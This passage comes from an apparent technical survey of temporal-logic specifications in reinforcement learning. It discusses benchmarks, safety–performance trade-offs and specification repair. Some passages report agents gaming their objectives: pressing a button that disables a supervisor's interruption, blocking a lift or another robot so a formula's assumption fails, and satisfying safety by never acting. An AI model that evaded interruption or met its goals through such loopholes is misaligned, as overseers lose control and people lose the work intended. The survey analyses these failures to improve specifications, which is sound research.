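| RAD-embeddings | encoded automaton | 92% | 69% | – |
| GCRL-LTL | current subgoal | 85% | 63% | 46% |
| LTL2Action | encoded formula | 58% | 4% | – |

A policy that receives only the current subgoal doesn't face an unfamiliar input when the formula gets longer. This helps GenZ-LTL, but GCRL-LTL has the same advantage and still did badly on new formulas. The violation rates suggest that GenZ-LTL also benefits from treating safety as an explicit constraint, which none of the other four methods does.

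All the methods did worse with more complicated robots, camera images instead of distance readings, or moving zones. In tests with two robots, Guo and colleagues gave each robot a policy trained for a single robot and used a central program to track the formula. On tasks where both robots had to be in given zones at the same time, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 69% of runs and violated the formula in 1%, and the robots ran out of time in the other 30%.

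*JAXOLOTL* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026), a benchmark from a rival team, is less favourable to GenZ-LTL. It reimplements six methods in a common framework, including DeepLTL and two newer methods, SemLTL and StructLTL, that members of the team had helped to develop. The team trained each method ten times and ran 512 test episodes per formula. On formulas for tasks that end, GenZ-LTL still came first wherever it could use its simplified observations, with success rates of at least 99%. With full observations, its success rate on a simulated robot arm fell to 45%, against 94% for StructLTL. In a warehouse environment where the robot also handles objects, the simplification was impossible, and GenZ-LTL reached 84%, against 96% for StructLTL.

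Labels are another difficulty. Jackermeier and colleagues trained the arm with more and more coloured zones but kept the test formulas the same. With 11 colours, GenZ-LTL with full observations had lost most of its success rate. StructLTL was the strongest general method up to nine colours, then dropped sharply. Only GenZ-LTL with simplified observations was unaffected, because it never has to tell the colours apart. Both benchmarks also give every agent correct labels, which a real robot would not have.

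### Short-sighted choices

The best way to finish one stage can make the next stage harder. Suppose the delivery robot also had to return to its charger after a delivery. The short route has a 95% chance of completing the delivery but ends in a loading bay, from which the robot gets back only 60% of the time. The long route has a 90% chance and ends at a front door, from which the robot gets back 99% of the time. A robot that considers only the current subgoal takes the short route, so its chance of completing both stages is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. The long route would have given it a chance of 0.90 × 0.99 ≈ 0.89.

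Jackermeier and colleagues compared methods in an environment with two one-way conveyor belts. The agent chooses a belt at the first step and can't leave it. Both belts pass every subgoal except the last, which is at the end of only one belt. GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL chose the right belt half the time, which is no better than always taking the same one. The methods that receive the whole task generally kept high success rates, even with 32 subgoals.

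The researchers also changed ZoneEnv so that entering a purple zone removes all the green zones for the rest of the run. An agent that will need a green zone later must therefore avoid purple zones now, even though no edge of the automaton forbids entering them. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 70.0% of runs and GCRL-LTL in 66.9%, compared with 92.7% for StructLTL and 83.6% for DeepLTL. SemLTL also receives the whole task but succeeded in only 67.5%, so access to the later stages doesn't guarantee that a policy learns to use them. Manganaris and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in ACQL, whose goal value doesn't fully account for anything beyond the current subgoals.

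A subgoal may also be impossible. In "(not yellow) U ((blue and green) or magenta)", the agent can succeed by standing where blue and green overlap, or by reaching magenta. Guo and colleagues placed the blue and green zones close to the robot but not overlapping. Agents using the other methods tended to get stuck looking for an overlap. GenZ-LTL abandons a subgoal after somewhat longer than any subgoal took at the end of training, then tries the next best. The agent continues to avoid yellow during the failed attempt, so switching doesn't risk violating the formula. However, the failed attempt may have used up something the agent needs later, such as a green zone. If GenZ-LTL runs out of subgoals, it reports failure, even though a different order might have worked.

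### Targets that keep the rest of the task possible

One remedy from robotics is to change what counts as reaching a subgoal. *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control*, by Sharpless, So and colleagues, defines the value of a task at a state as the highest robustness the agent can achieve from there. The value of reaching a goal while avoiding an obstacle is at most the smaller of the two requirements' separate values. It can be lower, for example when the only road to the goal runs through the obstacle and the robot can meet either requirement but not both.

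Suppose a robot must visit A and B in any order and never enter D. The 2026 paper proves that this task has the same value as a single reach-avoid problem with a stricter target. The robot must avoid D and reach either A, at a state from which it can still visit B safely, or B, at a state from which it can still visit A safely. On the conveyor belts, a subgoal on the wrong belt would not count as a target, because the last subgoal is unreachable from there. Repeating this step on the rest of the task turns the whole formula into a graph of simple problems. For tasks without an end, the graph contains a loop, and a state counts as a target only if the robot can go round the loop again from there.

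The learning algorithm, VDPPO, trains one network for all the values in the graph and another for all the policies. Each value uses the current estimates for the later stages, so the stages learn together. In a simple simulation with a fixed order of visits, it reliably reached up to 128 targets in a row. It also had the highest success rate on three harder simulated tasks. In one of these, a team of robots herded other robots to a destination, and Sharpless and colleagues repeated this with real drones and a four-legged robot. The robots divided the work in a way nobody had programmed, with the drone flying through a narrow gap to collect the herd while the slower robot waited on the other side.

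If the order of visits is free, the graph needs a value for every subset of targets, about 1,000 for ten targets and a million for twenty. Automata grow the same way. Randomness is a more basic problem, because the proof relies on rules for maxima and minima that fail once the agent has to average over random outcomes. The decomposition would therefore no longer be exact for the delivery robot, whose routes fail at random, though this kind of method can reportedly still work in practice.

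## Why safety and performance conflict inside one formula

The delivery robot's formula is "F goal and G not crash", and the highest probability of satisfying it is 0.95, on the short route. A robot that has learned perfectly therefore takes the short route and crashes in one run out of twenty, even though it would never crash on the long route. Every run that fails the formula scores 0, so a crash counts the same as getting stuck somewhere harmless. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes how a policy can violate such a formula by touching a hazard on its way to the goal or by staying safe but never arriving.

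This scoring treats a crash as exactly as bad as getting stuck. The robot gets stuck on the long route 10% of the time, so it would take the short route at any crash risk below 10%.

Suppose the designer values a delivery at 1, a harmless failure at 0 and a crash at −c. The short route is then worth 0.95 − 0.05c and the long route 0.90. These are equal when c is 1, so the robot's choice of the short route is right only if a crash does less damage than a delivery does good. That may be true if the robot bumps into a padded wall, but not if it hits a person.

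### One combined formula or three ranked objectives

Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic (2021), in *Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers*, worked through such a case on a grid of 5 × 6 cells. The agent moves up, down, left or right. It goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. If a wall or an obstacle blocks the move, it stays where it is. Some cells are dead ends that it can never leave.

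The safety formula is "G not (d and X d)", which forbids the agent from spending two steps in a row in a cell labelled d. The task formula is "G F b and F G c", which requires the agent to keep returning to the cell labelled b and to eventually stay in the right-hand part of the grid, labelled c. The agent also earns a reward of 1 for every step in one corner cell on the right. This reward represents "quality of control", such as low energy use, which the formulas don't cover.

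The agent can take two routes to the right-hand side. The first goes through d. The agent always gets across eventually, but with probability 0.2 it slips sideways as it leaves d, hits the boundary or an obstacle, and spends a second step in d. The second route passes through two cells that lie between dead ends. The agent gets through each cell with probability 0.8, so it gets through both with probability 0.64.

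| Route | Safety formula true | Task formula true | Both true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through d | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Between the dead ends | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

An agent that maximises the probability of the combined formula goes through d and is safe with probability 0.8. Bozkurt and colleagues instead rank the objectives. Their algorithm first keeps only the actions with the highest probability of staying safe, and among those, only the actions with the highest probability of completing the task. It then uses the reward to choose among the actions that remain. The resulting agent goes between the dead ends and is safe with probability 1.

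The ranked agent trained for about 131,000 episodes of roughly 1,000 steps each. In the cell to the left of d, it learned to use only the action "left", because even "up" or "down" could make it slip into d. It risked dead ends only in the two cells where it had no alternative. Once on the right, it would have earned the most by staying in the corner cell forever, but the task formula also requires visits to b. The agent therefore took a random action 5% of the time, which was enough to bring it back to b repeatedly. Its return was about 85, against a maximum of about 88.

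The figures for the combined formula were calculated, since the researchers trained only the ranked agent. The ranked agent gives up 36 percentage points of task success for 20 points of safety, and whether that is the better choice depends on what the labels stand for. Most designers would accept it if d were a pedestrian crossing, but they might well prefer the combined formula's route if d were only a busy corridor and the dead ends were ditches.

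### After the first violation

Suppose a collision did not end the delivery robot's run. The robot has knocked over a shelf, and it can either stop or drive on across the fallen goods. "G not crash" is already false, so the automaton is in its trap state and both options score 0. Which one the robot learns is therefore a matter of chance.

The designer can't fix this by adding the clause "G (crash → X stop)", which requires the robot to stop on the step after any crash. If the robot never crashes, the new clause is true anyway, and if it does crash, the whole formula is already false. The longer formula is therefore true of exactly the same runs as the old one.

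Philosophers and logicians who study norms call this the problem of contrary-to-duty obligations, which take effect when someone breaks another obligation. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of a drone that ought to reach a checkpoint with probability at least 0.7. If it slips north towards a playground instead, it has a new obligation to return to the start with probability at least 0.6 so that it can try again. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) uses a paradox based on such obligations to argue that LTL may be unsuitable for checking whether a system complies with norms.

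A logic designed for norms doesn't automatically solve the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) used a theorem prover to decide whether each action was permitted, and gave the agent a fixed punishment if it wasn't. Suppose the agent ought to do *a* and, failing that, ought to do *b* rather than *c*. Since it can take only one action at a time, the duty to do *a* rules out both *b* and *c*, and the agent gets the same punishment for either. Neufeld suggests penalties that depend on how much of the norm system an action violates.

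Another approach is to give the formula degrees of truth. *Robust Linear Temporal Logic* (2015) replaces true and false with five values. As *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2019) explains, "always p" can hold, or fail finitely often, infinitely often, at all but finitely many steps, or at every step. A robot that scrapes a wall once gets a higher value than one that scrapes it every day forever. The scale is coarse, though, because any finite number of scrapes gets the same value, whether it is one or a thousand.

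### Safety by inaction

A robot that waits forever satisfies "G not crash" with probability 1, but it scores 0 on the combined formula because it never delivers. The conjunction protects performance in this respect, but an engineer who rewards the clauses separately loses that protection.

Suppose the robot gets 1 point for a run without a crash and 1 point for a delivery. Both routes then score 1.90 on average and waiting scores 1, so a fully trained robot would still set off. But an untrained robot might crash in half of its attempts and deliver in a tenth of them, which gives it 0.6 points on average. It would score higher by standing still, but then it would get no practice at driving.

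If every route is risky, inaction can be optimal even after full training. Suppose only the short route exists, and a run without a crash earns w points instead of 1. Setting off has an expected reward of 0.95w + 0.95 and waiting earns w, so the robot waits if w is above 19. An engineer who takes crashes seriously could easily choose a weight of 100. Krasowski and colleagues list as one pitfall of putting safety into the reward that the agent may learn to act safely but ignore its task.

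Ansarifard and colleagues trained models on recorded runs on a grid with bombs and goals. A parameter α sets how much weight training gives to satisfying a formula rather than imitating the recordings. With the formula "G not bomb" and α up to 0.4, one type of model, the Decision Transformer, always hit a bomb. At 0.6 it hit no bombs but never reached a goal. At 0.8 it avoided the bombs and reached a goal every time.

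Adding "F goal" to the formula did not change the pattern. The model at α = 0.6 satisfied the new formula in none of its runs, so the formula did not reward its inactivity. Something in the training was responsible, but with three training runs per setting it is hard to say what. A second type of model shows more simply that a pure safety score is a poor measure of usefulness. After training on "G not bomb", it satisfied that formula in about 50% of runs but reached a goal in fewer than 3%.

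### "If–then" rules that come true by default

An "if–then" clause is true whenever its "if" part is false. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, measured how often it occurs in learned policies. One test used FrozenLake, a standard grid in which an agent must cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole, with the formula

F goal and G not hole and G (act → F reset).

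The formula requires an agent that enters the square "act" to visit "reset" later. Two paths of eight moves lead safely to the goal. One passes through both squares, and the other avoids "act". Both satisfy the formula and earn the same task reward.

Bacchiani tests whether the reset clause played any part in a successful run by asking whether the run would still satisfy the formula if "reset" were impossible. The path that avoids "act" would, so the clause played no part in it. Over 50 training runs, agents rewarded only for satisfying the whole formula left the clause unused about 24 percentage points more often than comparable policies did. Agents that also received a shaping reward left it unused about 17 points less often. In a taxi task with a similar maintenance rule, every learned policy avoided the situation that would have triggered the rule.

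The designer may want the agent to avoid the trigger. For example, a robot that must stop after a collision should ideally never collide. But if it never collides, its probability of satisfying the formula isn't evidence that it would stop after a collision.

Deleting a clause and retraining does not reliably show whether the clause mattered. If some policy satisfies the full formula with probability 1, it is also optimal for the formula without the clause, so any difference between the two trained agents may come from how the learner chose among optimal policies. Bacchiani also checked 173 published specifications for more basic obstacles to such experiments, and only 631 of the 4,526 formula parts passed.

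Vacuous satisfaction does more damage when the "if" part is about somebody else and the agent can interfere. Many specifications for controllers have a form known as GR(1), short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1":

(G F A₁ and … and G F Aₘ) → (G F G₁ and … and G F Gₙ).

The A's are assumptions about the environment, and the G's are guarantees the system must provide. (GR(1) specifications can also contain safety conditions on both sides.) Suppose the delivery robot depends on a lift, and its formula is "if the lift keeps arriving, then deliveries keep happening". If the robot works normally, it keeps delivering forever with probability 0.9 and otherwise breaks down while the lift continues to run. If it parks in the lift's doorway, the lift never arrives again, so the "if" part is false and the formula is satisfied with probability 1. A learner that maximises the probability of satisfying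 the formula will therefore block the lift.

Software that constructs controllers from such formulas does produce this behaviour. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a six-cell maze in which a robot must keep visiting two opposite corners. A second robot uses the same narrow passage, and the specification assumes that it keeps visiting the other two corners. A reasonable strategy is to wait for the second robot to pass and then go. The strategy generated by slugs, a standard tool, instead waits until the second robot leaves one of its corners, then moves the first robot there and keeps it there forever. The second robot can no longer visit both its corners, so the assumption fails and the first robot meets its specification without doing its task.

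Majumdar and colleagues want a strategy that always leaves the environment some way to meet its assumptions. They show that no rewritten GR(1) formula, or any other ω-regular objective, can express this requirement. Whether a run satisfies such an objective depends only on that run, but the requirement also depends on what could still have happened at each point. It therefore has to be a restriction on the strategy, which their modified algorithm imposes. The algorithm's worst-case running time grows at the same rate as that of the usual one.

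A related problem arises even when a robot doesn't cheat. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) considers a vacuum cleaner that must keep visiting every room, provided that every door keeps opening. The cleaner could cheat by blocking a door, but the whole formula also becomes true if someone else locks one door for good. The cleaner then no longer has to visit any room, even those with open doors.

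### Clauses that cannot all hold

*Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021) lists seven requirements for a car on a race track. The car must finish a lap and never hit the walls. It should also stay near the centre, keep its speed above a minimum and below a maximum, steer gently and avoid jerky commands. Each requirement is sensible alone, but a car that always stays above the minimum speed and always steers gently can't take a tight bend.

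If the track has such a bend and the designer joins all seven with "and", the formula is false on every run that reaches the bend. Every policy then has a satisfaction probability of 0, so a learner has no reason to prefer a careful lap with one sharp turn over driving straight into the wall.

Engineers who build controllers often check for such problems first. *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* (2021) defines a GR(1) specification as realizable if the system has a strategy that satisfies it whatever the environment does. Realizability is too strict a test when the environment is random. The delivery robot would fail on both routes if an opponent could choose the outcomes, but it can succeed 95% of the time when they are random. It is more useful to check whether any policy has a probability above 0 of satisfying the specification.

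A priority order among the clauses determines which one the agent should break when they conflict, but it can create a loophole. In Neufeld's system, an agent that breaks a lower norm to obey a higher one counts as fully compliant. That seems right for a parent who speeds to get a dying child to hospital, but wrong for an agent whose own earlier choices made the conflict unavoidable, because the agent then has no incentive to avoid such conflicts.

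### Qualities that the formula leaves out

The delivery robot's formula doesn't mention energy, noise or wear. If two ways of driving the long route both deliver with probability 0.90, the robot may pick either, even if one uses ten times as much energy. If the wasteful way instead delivers with probability 0.901, the robot must choose it, because even the smallest gain in satisfaction probability outweighs any difference in qualities the formula omits.

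A separate reward can break ties, but it can also conflict with a formula about endless behaviour. Bozkurt and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns 1 point per step in one place and nothing in another, labelled b, which it must visit infinitely often ("G F b"). For any schedule of visits to b, one with rarer visits earns more and still satisfies the formula. Policies can come ever closer to the limit on reward, but none reaches it, so Bozkurt and colleagues' algorithm aims for near-optimal reward.

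### Finding where a conflict comes from

A conflict between safety and performance can exist in the world, whatever the specification. It can also come from the way the formula sorts outcomes into successes and failures, or from the translation of the formula into a reward. An engineer who can calculate or estimate the relevant probabilities can tell these cases apart in three steps:

1. List the outcomes that matter, such as deliveries, crashes and energy use, and work out each one separately for every available policy. If no single policy is best on all of them, the conflict is in the world.
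2. Find the policy with the highest satisfaction probability and look at its separate outcomes. If the designer would rather have another available policy, the formula has combined the outcomes badly.
3. Find the policy that earns the highest expected reward. If its satisfaction probability is below the maximum, the translation is at fault.

The table applies these steps to three situations from the delivery example. The reward is 1 on delivery, with a discount factor of 0.99.

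| Situation | Best on every outcome | Highest satisfaction probability | Highest reward | Origin of the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original routes | None: short delivers more, long never crashes | Short | Short | World, then formula |
| Short route with a 15% crash risk | Long | Long | Short | Reward translation |
| After a collision, stop or drive on | Stop | Tie at 0 | Tie at 0 | Formula |

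With the original routes, any method has to give up either some deliveries or some safety. The formula determines how much safety is traded for each delivery. In step 2, the designer decides whether that trade-off is acceptable, which is a value judgement that no calculation can replace.

Bacchiani reports a conflict in a grid environment from a published safety benchmark. An agent has to reach a goal, a supervisor may interrupt it, and a button on the grid disables the interruption. Agents trained on the ordinary task reward pressed the button in 47 of 50 training runs. Agents trained on "F goal and G not button" never pressed it, and satisfied the formula with probability 0.5, the highest possible. The combined formula favoured safety here because pressing the button always violates it and scores 0. The delivery robot has only a small risk of crashing, and a conjunction lets the agent accept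 a small risk if that raises its chance of success.

Discounting that undervalues distant crashes and robustness scores that mix units are both conflicts of translation. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how much a margin-based reward can still guarantee. Let U be a run's score, which is at most 0 if the run violates the specification and never exceeds a maximum U*. Then

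satisfaction probability ≥ (expected U) / U*.

The bound can be loose. If U* is 1 and a policy always succeeds with a score of 0.2, the bound guarantees a satisfaction probability of only 0.2, although the true probability is 1. As with average robustness, the learner may still select a policy that fails more often but succeeds by larger margins.

The third step concerns the best policy for the reward, which a learner may never find. On one of Bacchiani's grids, agents rewarded only for satisfying the formula failed in all 28 training runs, some with up to two million episodes. With a shaping reward that has the same optimal policies, all 28 runs succeeded. An engineer who saw only the failures might wrongly conclude that the requirements were incompatible.

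### How far a separate safety requirement helps

A defender of temporal logic can reply that the language isn't at fault. The designer asked for a delivery without a crash, and the short route is the most likely to achieve that. Someone who thinks a crash is worse than an undelivered package can state that additional preference separately.

This defence succeeds for conflicts of translation. When the short route has a 15% crash risk, the formula ranks the long route first, so the engineer should repair the reward. The defence also works well when unlike failures receive the same score. If the designer limits the crash probability to 1%, or ranks safety above delivery, the robot takes the long route. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) makes a similar separation, using a reward to describe the agent's mission and a logical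 formula to describe the norms it must respect. The paper's home-care robot should finish its tasks quickly, but on most days breakfast should come after the shower, and the person may linger over coffee. The method finds only a locally optimal policy, so a better one may exist.

The norms in that work can contain probabilities, such as "with probability at least 0.5, reach the goal and avoid the pit". LTL cannot express such a threshold or give one clause more weight than another. Under this defence, a single LTL formula therefore cannot be the whole task. The designer has to add a number or a ranking, and the formula does not determine which to add.

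Stating safety separately can make inaction more attractive. Under a strict ranking, the delivery robot takes the long route only because the crash risk there is exactly 0, the same as for waiting. If the risk were one in a million, waiting would rank higher and the robot would never leave. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) states the assumption behind such rankings that even the tiniest gain in the first objective outweighs a large gain in the second.

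A separate safety probability doesn't help after a violation and may do harm. Once the robot has crashed, its probability of a crash-free run is 0 whatever it does, so every action counts as equally safe. Under the ranking of Bozkurt and colleagues, the robot then chooses actions by the next objective, so it would drive over the fallen goods if that improved its chance of delivering.

Counting violations helps here. The agent in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) learns one value for reward and another for violations. It first selects the actions with the least expected violation, and uses the reward only to choose among those. A second collision still counts against the agent, so it has a reason to avoid further collisions after the first. For runs of limited length, the paper advises against discounting violations, so that a distant but unavoidable violation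 keeps its full weight.

When clauses cannot all hold, separating them works if the designer knows which ones may be violated. Berducci and colleagues class the car's speed and steering limits as comfort requirements and leave comfort out of the definition of success, so the car can slow down for the bend. This approach does not resolve conflicts between two safety requirements.

The defence is weakest for "if–then" rules. The robot in the lift doorway hasn't hit anything, so it would also pass a separate safety requirement. A designer who anticipates this case can forbid the robot from standing there, but must also foresee every other way the robot could make the "if" part false.

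## Feedback that finds and repairs a faulty specification

The delivery robot's formula favours the short route, despite its 5% crash risk. If the designer finds that risk unacceptable, they have to change the formula, because more training won't help. Suppose the short route goes through a passage labelled "narrow". Adding the clause "G not narrow" rules out that route, so the robot takes the long one.

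To repair a specification, someone trains an agent or analyses the formula, finds out what goes wrong, changes the formula or has an algorithm change it, and then repeats the process. Rewards and ratings normally help the agent's policy improve at a fixed task, whereas feedback about the formula changes the task itself and therefore what counts as success.

Adding "G not narrow" makes the formula stronger, so every run that satisfies the new formula also satisfies the old one. If the formula is weakened instead, every run that satisfied the old formula still satisfies the new one, but so do other runs, and an agent can therefore satisfy the new formula and still fail the original task.

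### Repairing a shield when an assumption fails

A shield blocks or replaces unsafe actions, and it often depends on assumptions about the environment. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes how to repair the specification behind a shield when one of these assumptions turns out to be false. The specifications have the GR(1) form from the previous section, "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold".

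One example is a pump in a mine. The pump must run on the step after high water and must be off on the step after methane, because the pump could ignite the gas. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules contradict each other and the shield has no permitted action left.

When a monitor detects the violation, the system pauses the agent and repairs the specification in three steps:

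1. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened. In the mine, it can simply remove the assumption about water and methane.
2. A synthesis tool checks whether some strategy can still meet every guarantee, whatever the environment does within the new assumptions. If so, the guarantees stay as they were and the tool builds a new shield.
3. If not, the tool produces a counter-strategy, which shows how the environment could force a violation. The learning program uses it to weaken the guarantees, and repeats this until a suitable strategy exists.

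The mine needs the third step. The pumping rule becomes "G (high water and not methane → X pump)", and the methane rule stays.

Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired specification is realizable, that its assumptions allow the observed run, and that neither the assumptions nor the guarantees have become stronger. The agent can therefore carry on from where it stopped.

The shield also permits only actions after which some strategy can still achieve all the recurring (liveness) goals, but it doesn't make the agent pursue them. In an extended version of the mine, high water must always recede eventually. No strategy can guarantee this if methane may stay forever, so the researchers added the assumption that periods of two methane-free steps keep occurring. No finite run can prove this assumption false, so the monitor can only warn that no such period has occurred for a long time.

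The researchers trained agents in a mine where the original assumption held and tested them in one where it sometimes failed. Rewards are negative because they consist of pumping costs and penalties for high water.

| Controller | Reward in the test | Obeyed the repaired rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original specification | −821 | 0% |
| Fixed controller, repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |
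| Learning agent, no shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learning agent, original shield | −747 | 0% |
| Learning agent, adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |

The agent earned almost as much reward with the adaptive shield as with the original shield. The agent also did much better than a fixed controller that followed the same repaired rules.

The second test used the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must not run out of oxygen. Under the specification, oxygen falls by one unit per step under water, but in the test it fell by two once the level reached 48. With the original shield, the submarine ran out of oxygen in essentially every test episode. With the adaptive shield, it never ran out, and the average reward was 59. With a shield that had the correct oxygen rule from the start, the average was 76, though both figures varied a lot between training runs. Two methods that learned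 safety constraints without a shield also kept the submarine supplied with oxygen, but their average reward was only about 20.

According to the repair log, the system made the specification realizable again by deleting two of the goals for rescuing divers. The success rate in this test depends only on oxygen, so a submarine could score 100% without rescuing anyone.

Logic alone doesn't determine which clause to weaken, either. In the mine, weakening the methane rule would also have removed the contradiction, but the researchers kept it because they judged that pumping while methane is present is highly dangerous. If flooding had been the greater danger, the same repair would have weakened the more important clause.

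The delivery robot has a related problem. Suppose its specification assumes that neither route ever fails. After one crash on the short route and one run stuck on the long route, the repair removes both assumptions. The synthesis tool treats the environment as an opponent, which could now prevent delivery on either route, so the repair has to weaken the delivery clause without taking the 90% chance of delivery into account. If it deletes the clause, only "G not crash" remains, which the robot can satisfy by waiting forever. The new shield would still allow the long route, but the specification would no longer give the robot a reason to take it.

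### Strengthening a formula to make it easier to learn

A formula can also be correct but give the learner too little guidance. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, which strengthens such formulas automatically. It works with SpectRL, a simple language for finite tasks, which are built by joining subtasks of the form "reach this region while staying inside that one" with "then" and "or". Software turns the formula into a graph in which each edge is a subtask, and the agent learns a policy for each edge.

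If the success rate on an edge is below a chosen threshold, AutoSpec samples runs and tries four kinds of change, in this order:

- It shrinks the target region to the part that runs actually reached, and forbids the area where runs failed.
- It adds a waypoint, using the midpoints of successful runs.
- It restricts the region where the subtask begins to states from which runs succeeded.
- It adds a detour through another region that is already in the graph.

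The proof of correctness shows that each change makes the formula stronger, so any run that satisfies the refined formula also satisfies the original. A run that reaches the smaller target has also reached the original target, and a run that begins in the smaller region also begins in the original region. A run through a waypoint still gets from the start of the edge to its end without leaving the permitted area. A detour has to obey the safety condition of the edge it replaces.

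It also follows that refinement can't raise the best achievable satisfaction probability. Any gain comes from making a good policy easier to find. In tests on a map of nine rooms, the gains were large:

| Difficulty | Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the target is a closed-off room | Smaller target | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest path uses a dangerous passage | Larger forbidden area | 30% | 75% |
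| The journey crosses many rooms | Waypoint | 20% | 90% |
| The goal is unreachable from part of the region where a stage begins | Smaller starting region | 40% | 80% |

The last change helps with the short-sighted choices described in the section on learning in stages. If the robot can return to its charger from the front door but often can't from the loading bay, AutoSpec can require the delivery stage to end at the front door.

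On maps of 100 rooms with random walls, refinement raised the success rate from about 20% to about 60% according to the paper's main text, or about 50% according to its appendix. Average computing time rose from about 240 to 390 seconds. None of these success rates reached the 99% threshold used in the experiments.

AutoSpec needs some successful runs. When Ambadkar and colleagues combined it with a learner that spread its training across all the edges at once, several edges had no successful runs, so AutoSpec could not refine them. Even with plenty of data, it may miss a useful refinement.

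AutoSpec would also not make the change that the delivery robot's designer wanted. It could find the dangerous passage from the crashes and forbid it, but success would then fall from 0.95 to 0.90, and it accepts a change only if the success rate rises above a threshold that the original formula did not reach. AutoSpec improves safety where safer behaviour also succeeds more often, as in the nine-room test with the dangerous passage, but it can't resolve a conflict between safety and success.

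### Asking people about single runs

None of these algorithms can check whether the original formula expresses what the designer wants. *Little Tricky Logic*, a 2022 study of how people misunderstand LTL, points out that if a user misreads a formula, the software will apply it anyway.

People often misread temporal logic formulas. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether every plan that satisfied a given formula would win a simple game of capture the flag. The player had to avoid opponents (a safety requirement) and bring a flag home (a liveness requirement). Participants were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three possible answers. They usually recognised formulas that guaranteed a win, but usually missed those that allowed a loss. Translating the symbols into English made no significant difference. The 13 participants who were familiar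 with formal methods did somewhat better, but were just as confident when they were wrong.

It may be easier to judge a single run than a formula. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) build a formula from such judgements. Their program lists all formulas up to a certain size that agree with the answers so far. It picks one as its current guess and looks for a run that satisfies either that guess or a rival formula, but not both. A person then says whether the run is acceptable, and the program discards every formula that disagrees with the answer. If no run separates the two formulas, they mean the same thing, and the program drops the rival without asking.

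In one example, a service robot must deliver each object before it picks up the next. At one point, the program's candidate formula requires only that a delivery follow every pickup at some later time. A rival formula also forbids another pickup in between. The run "pickup, pickup, deliver" satisfies the candidate but not the rival, so the program requests a label for it. The label is "unacceptable", which eliminates the candidate.

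Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 formulas with a simulated teacher. When the program compared its guess with every other remaining candidate, it found a formula equivalent to the right one every time. It needed 16.2 answers on average when any sequence of events was possible, and 12.5 when the runs had to be possible in a particular environment. Both averages include the answers for ten initial runs that the program did not choose for their usefulness. For the largest formulas, the program generated up to 5.1 million candidates.

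The teacher can also give hints, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery". When the program used correct hints to narrow its search, it needed up to 16% fewer answers. Incorrect hints used this way reduced the success rate to 54–74%. Using hints only to decide which rivals to compare first avoided this harm, but barely reduced the number of answers needed.

The experiments used a simulated teacher that never mislabelled a run. A real person will sometimes make mistakes, and one wrong answer is enough to eliminate the right formula. Someone who misjudges 5% of runs has a 56% chance of making at least one mistake in 16 answers. The experiments also assumed that the size of the right formula was known to within one symbol.

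Prasad, Austen and colleagues built a similar tool, Pick, for choosing among several candidate expressions, including LTL formulas. In their experiments, rating concrete scenarios worked significantly better than looking at the candidates themselves. Rating scenarios also helped people notice when none of the candidates was right.

### Showing what a preference would change

It also helps a designer to see how the agent would behave under a different formula. In *Generating Explainable Counterfactual Policies through Temporal Logic Queries*, Lequen, Legrand-Lixon and Saulières start from an existing policy whose reward function may be unknown. The user writes one or more preferences in LTL on finite traces, and software turns each into a reward machine. Another reward machine gives a reward of 1 for every action that matches the existing policy and −5 for every action that doesn't. The learning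 algorithm then searches for all policies that no other policy beats on every objective, and the user sees where each differs from the original.

In one experiment, an agent crossed a grid with cliffs. The user wanted it to collect a treasure and never stand next to a cliff, but the treasure was next to a cliff. The algorithm returned three policies: the original, one that collected the treasure, and one that stayed away from the cliffs. No policy did both, so the user could see that the preferences conflicted. On another map, where the treasure was in a safe place, the algorithm also found a policy that satisfied both.

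A preference can also reveal a flaw in the original policy. In a simulated restaurant, a waiter took 27 steps to serve and clear two tables. When the user asked that both tables never be dirty at the same time, the new policy finished two steps sooner.

Lequen and colleagues acknowledge that users may mean different things by "always". Their reward machine penalises only the first violation of a rule, but a user might want the agent to obey the rule as often as possible. The researchers plan to let users choose between these meanings.

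The experiments did not involve any users, so it is unclear whether seeing the alternatives helps people write better formulas. The environments were also small and had no randomness. The delivery robot's designer would benefit from seeing both routes side by side, but the method would first have to handle random outcomes, because the routes differ mainly in crash risk.

### Rare events and missing conditions

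Many systems learn from people's ratings of an agent's behaviour. Krasowski and colleagues warn that safety constraints are hard to convey this way if they are conditional or rarely apply. They give no measurements, but arithmetic supports their warning. Someone who watches 20 runs of the delivery robot's short route has a 36% chance of seeing no crash. If the crash risk were 1 in 1,000, that chance would be 98%.

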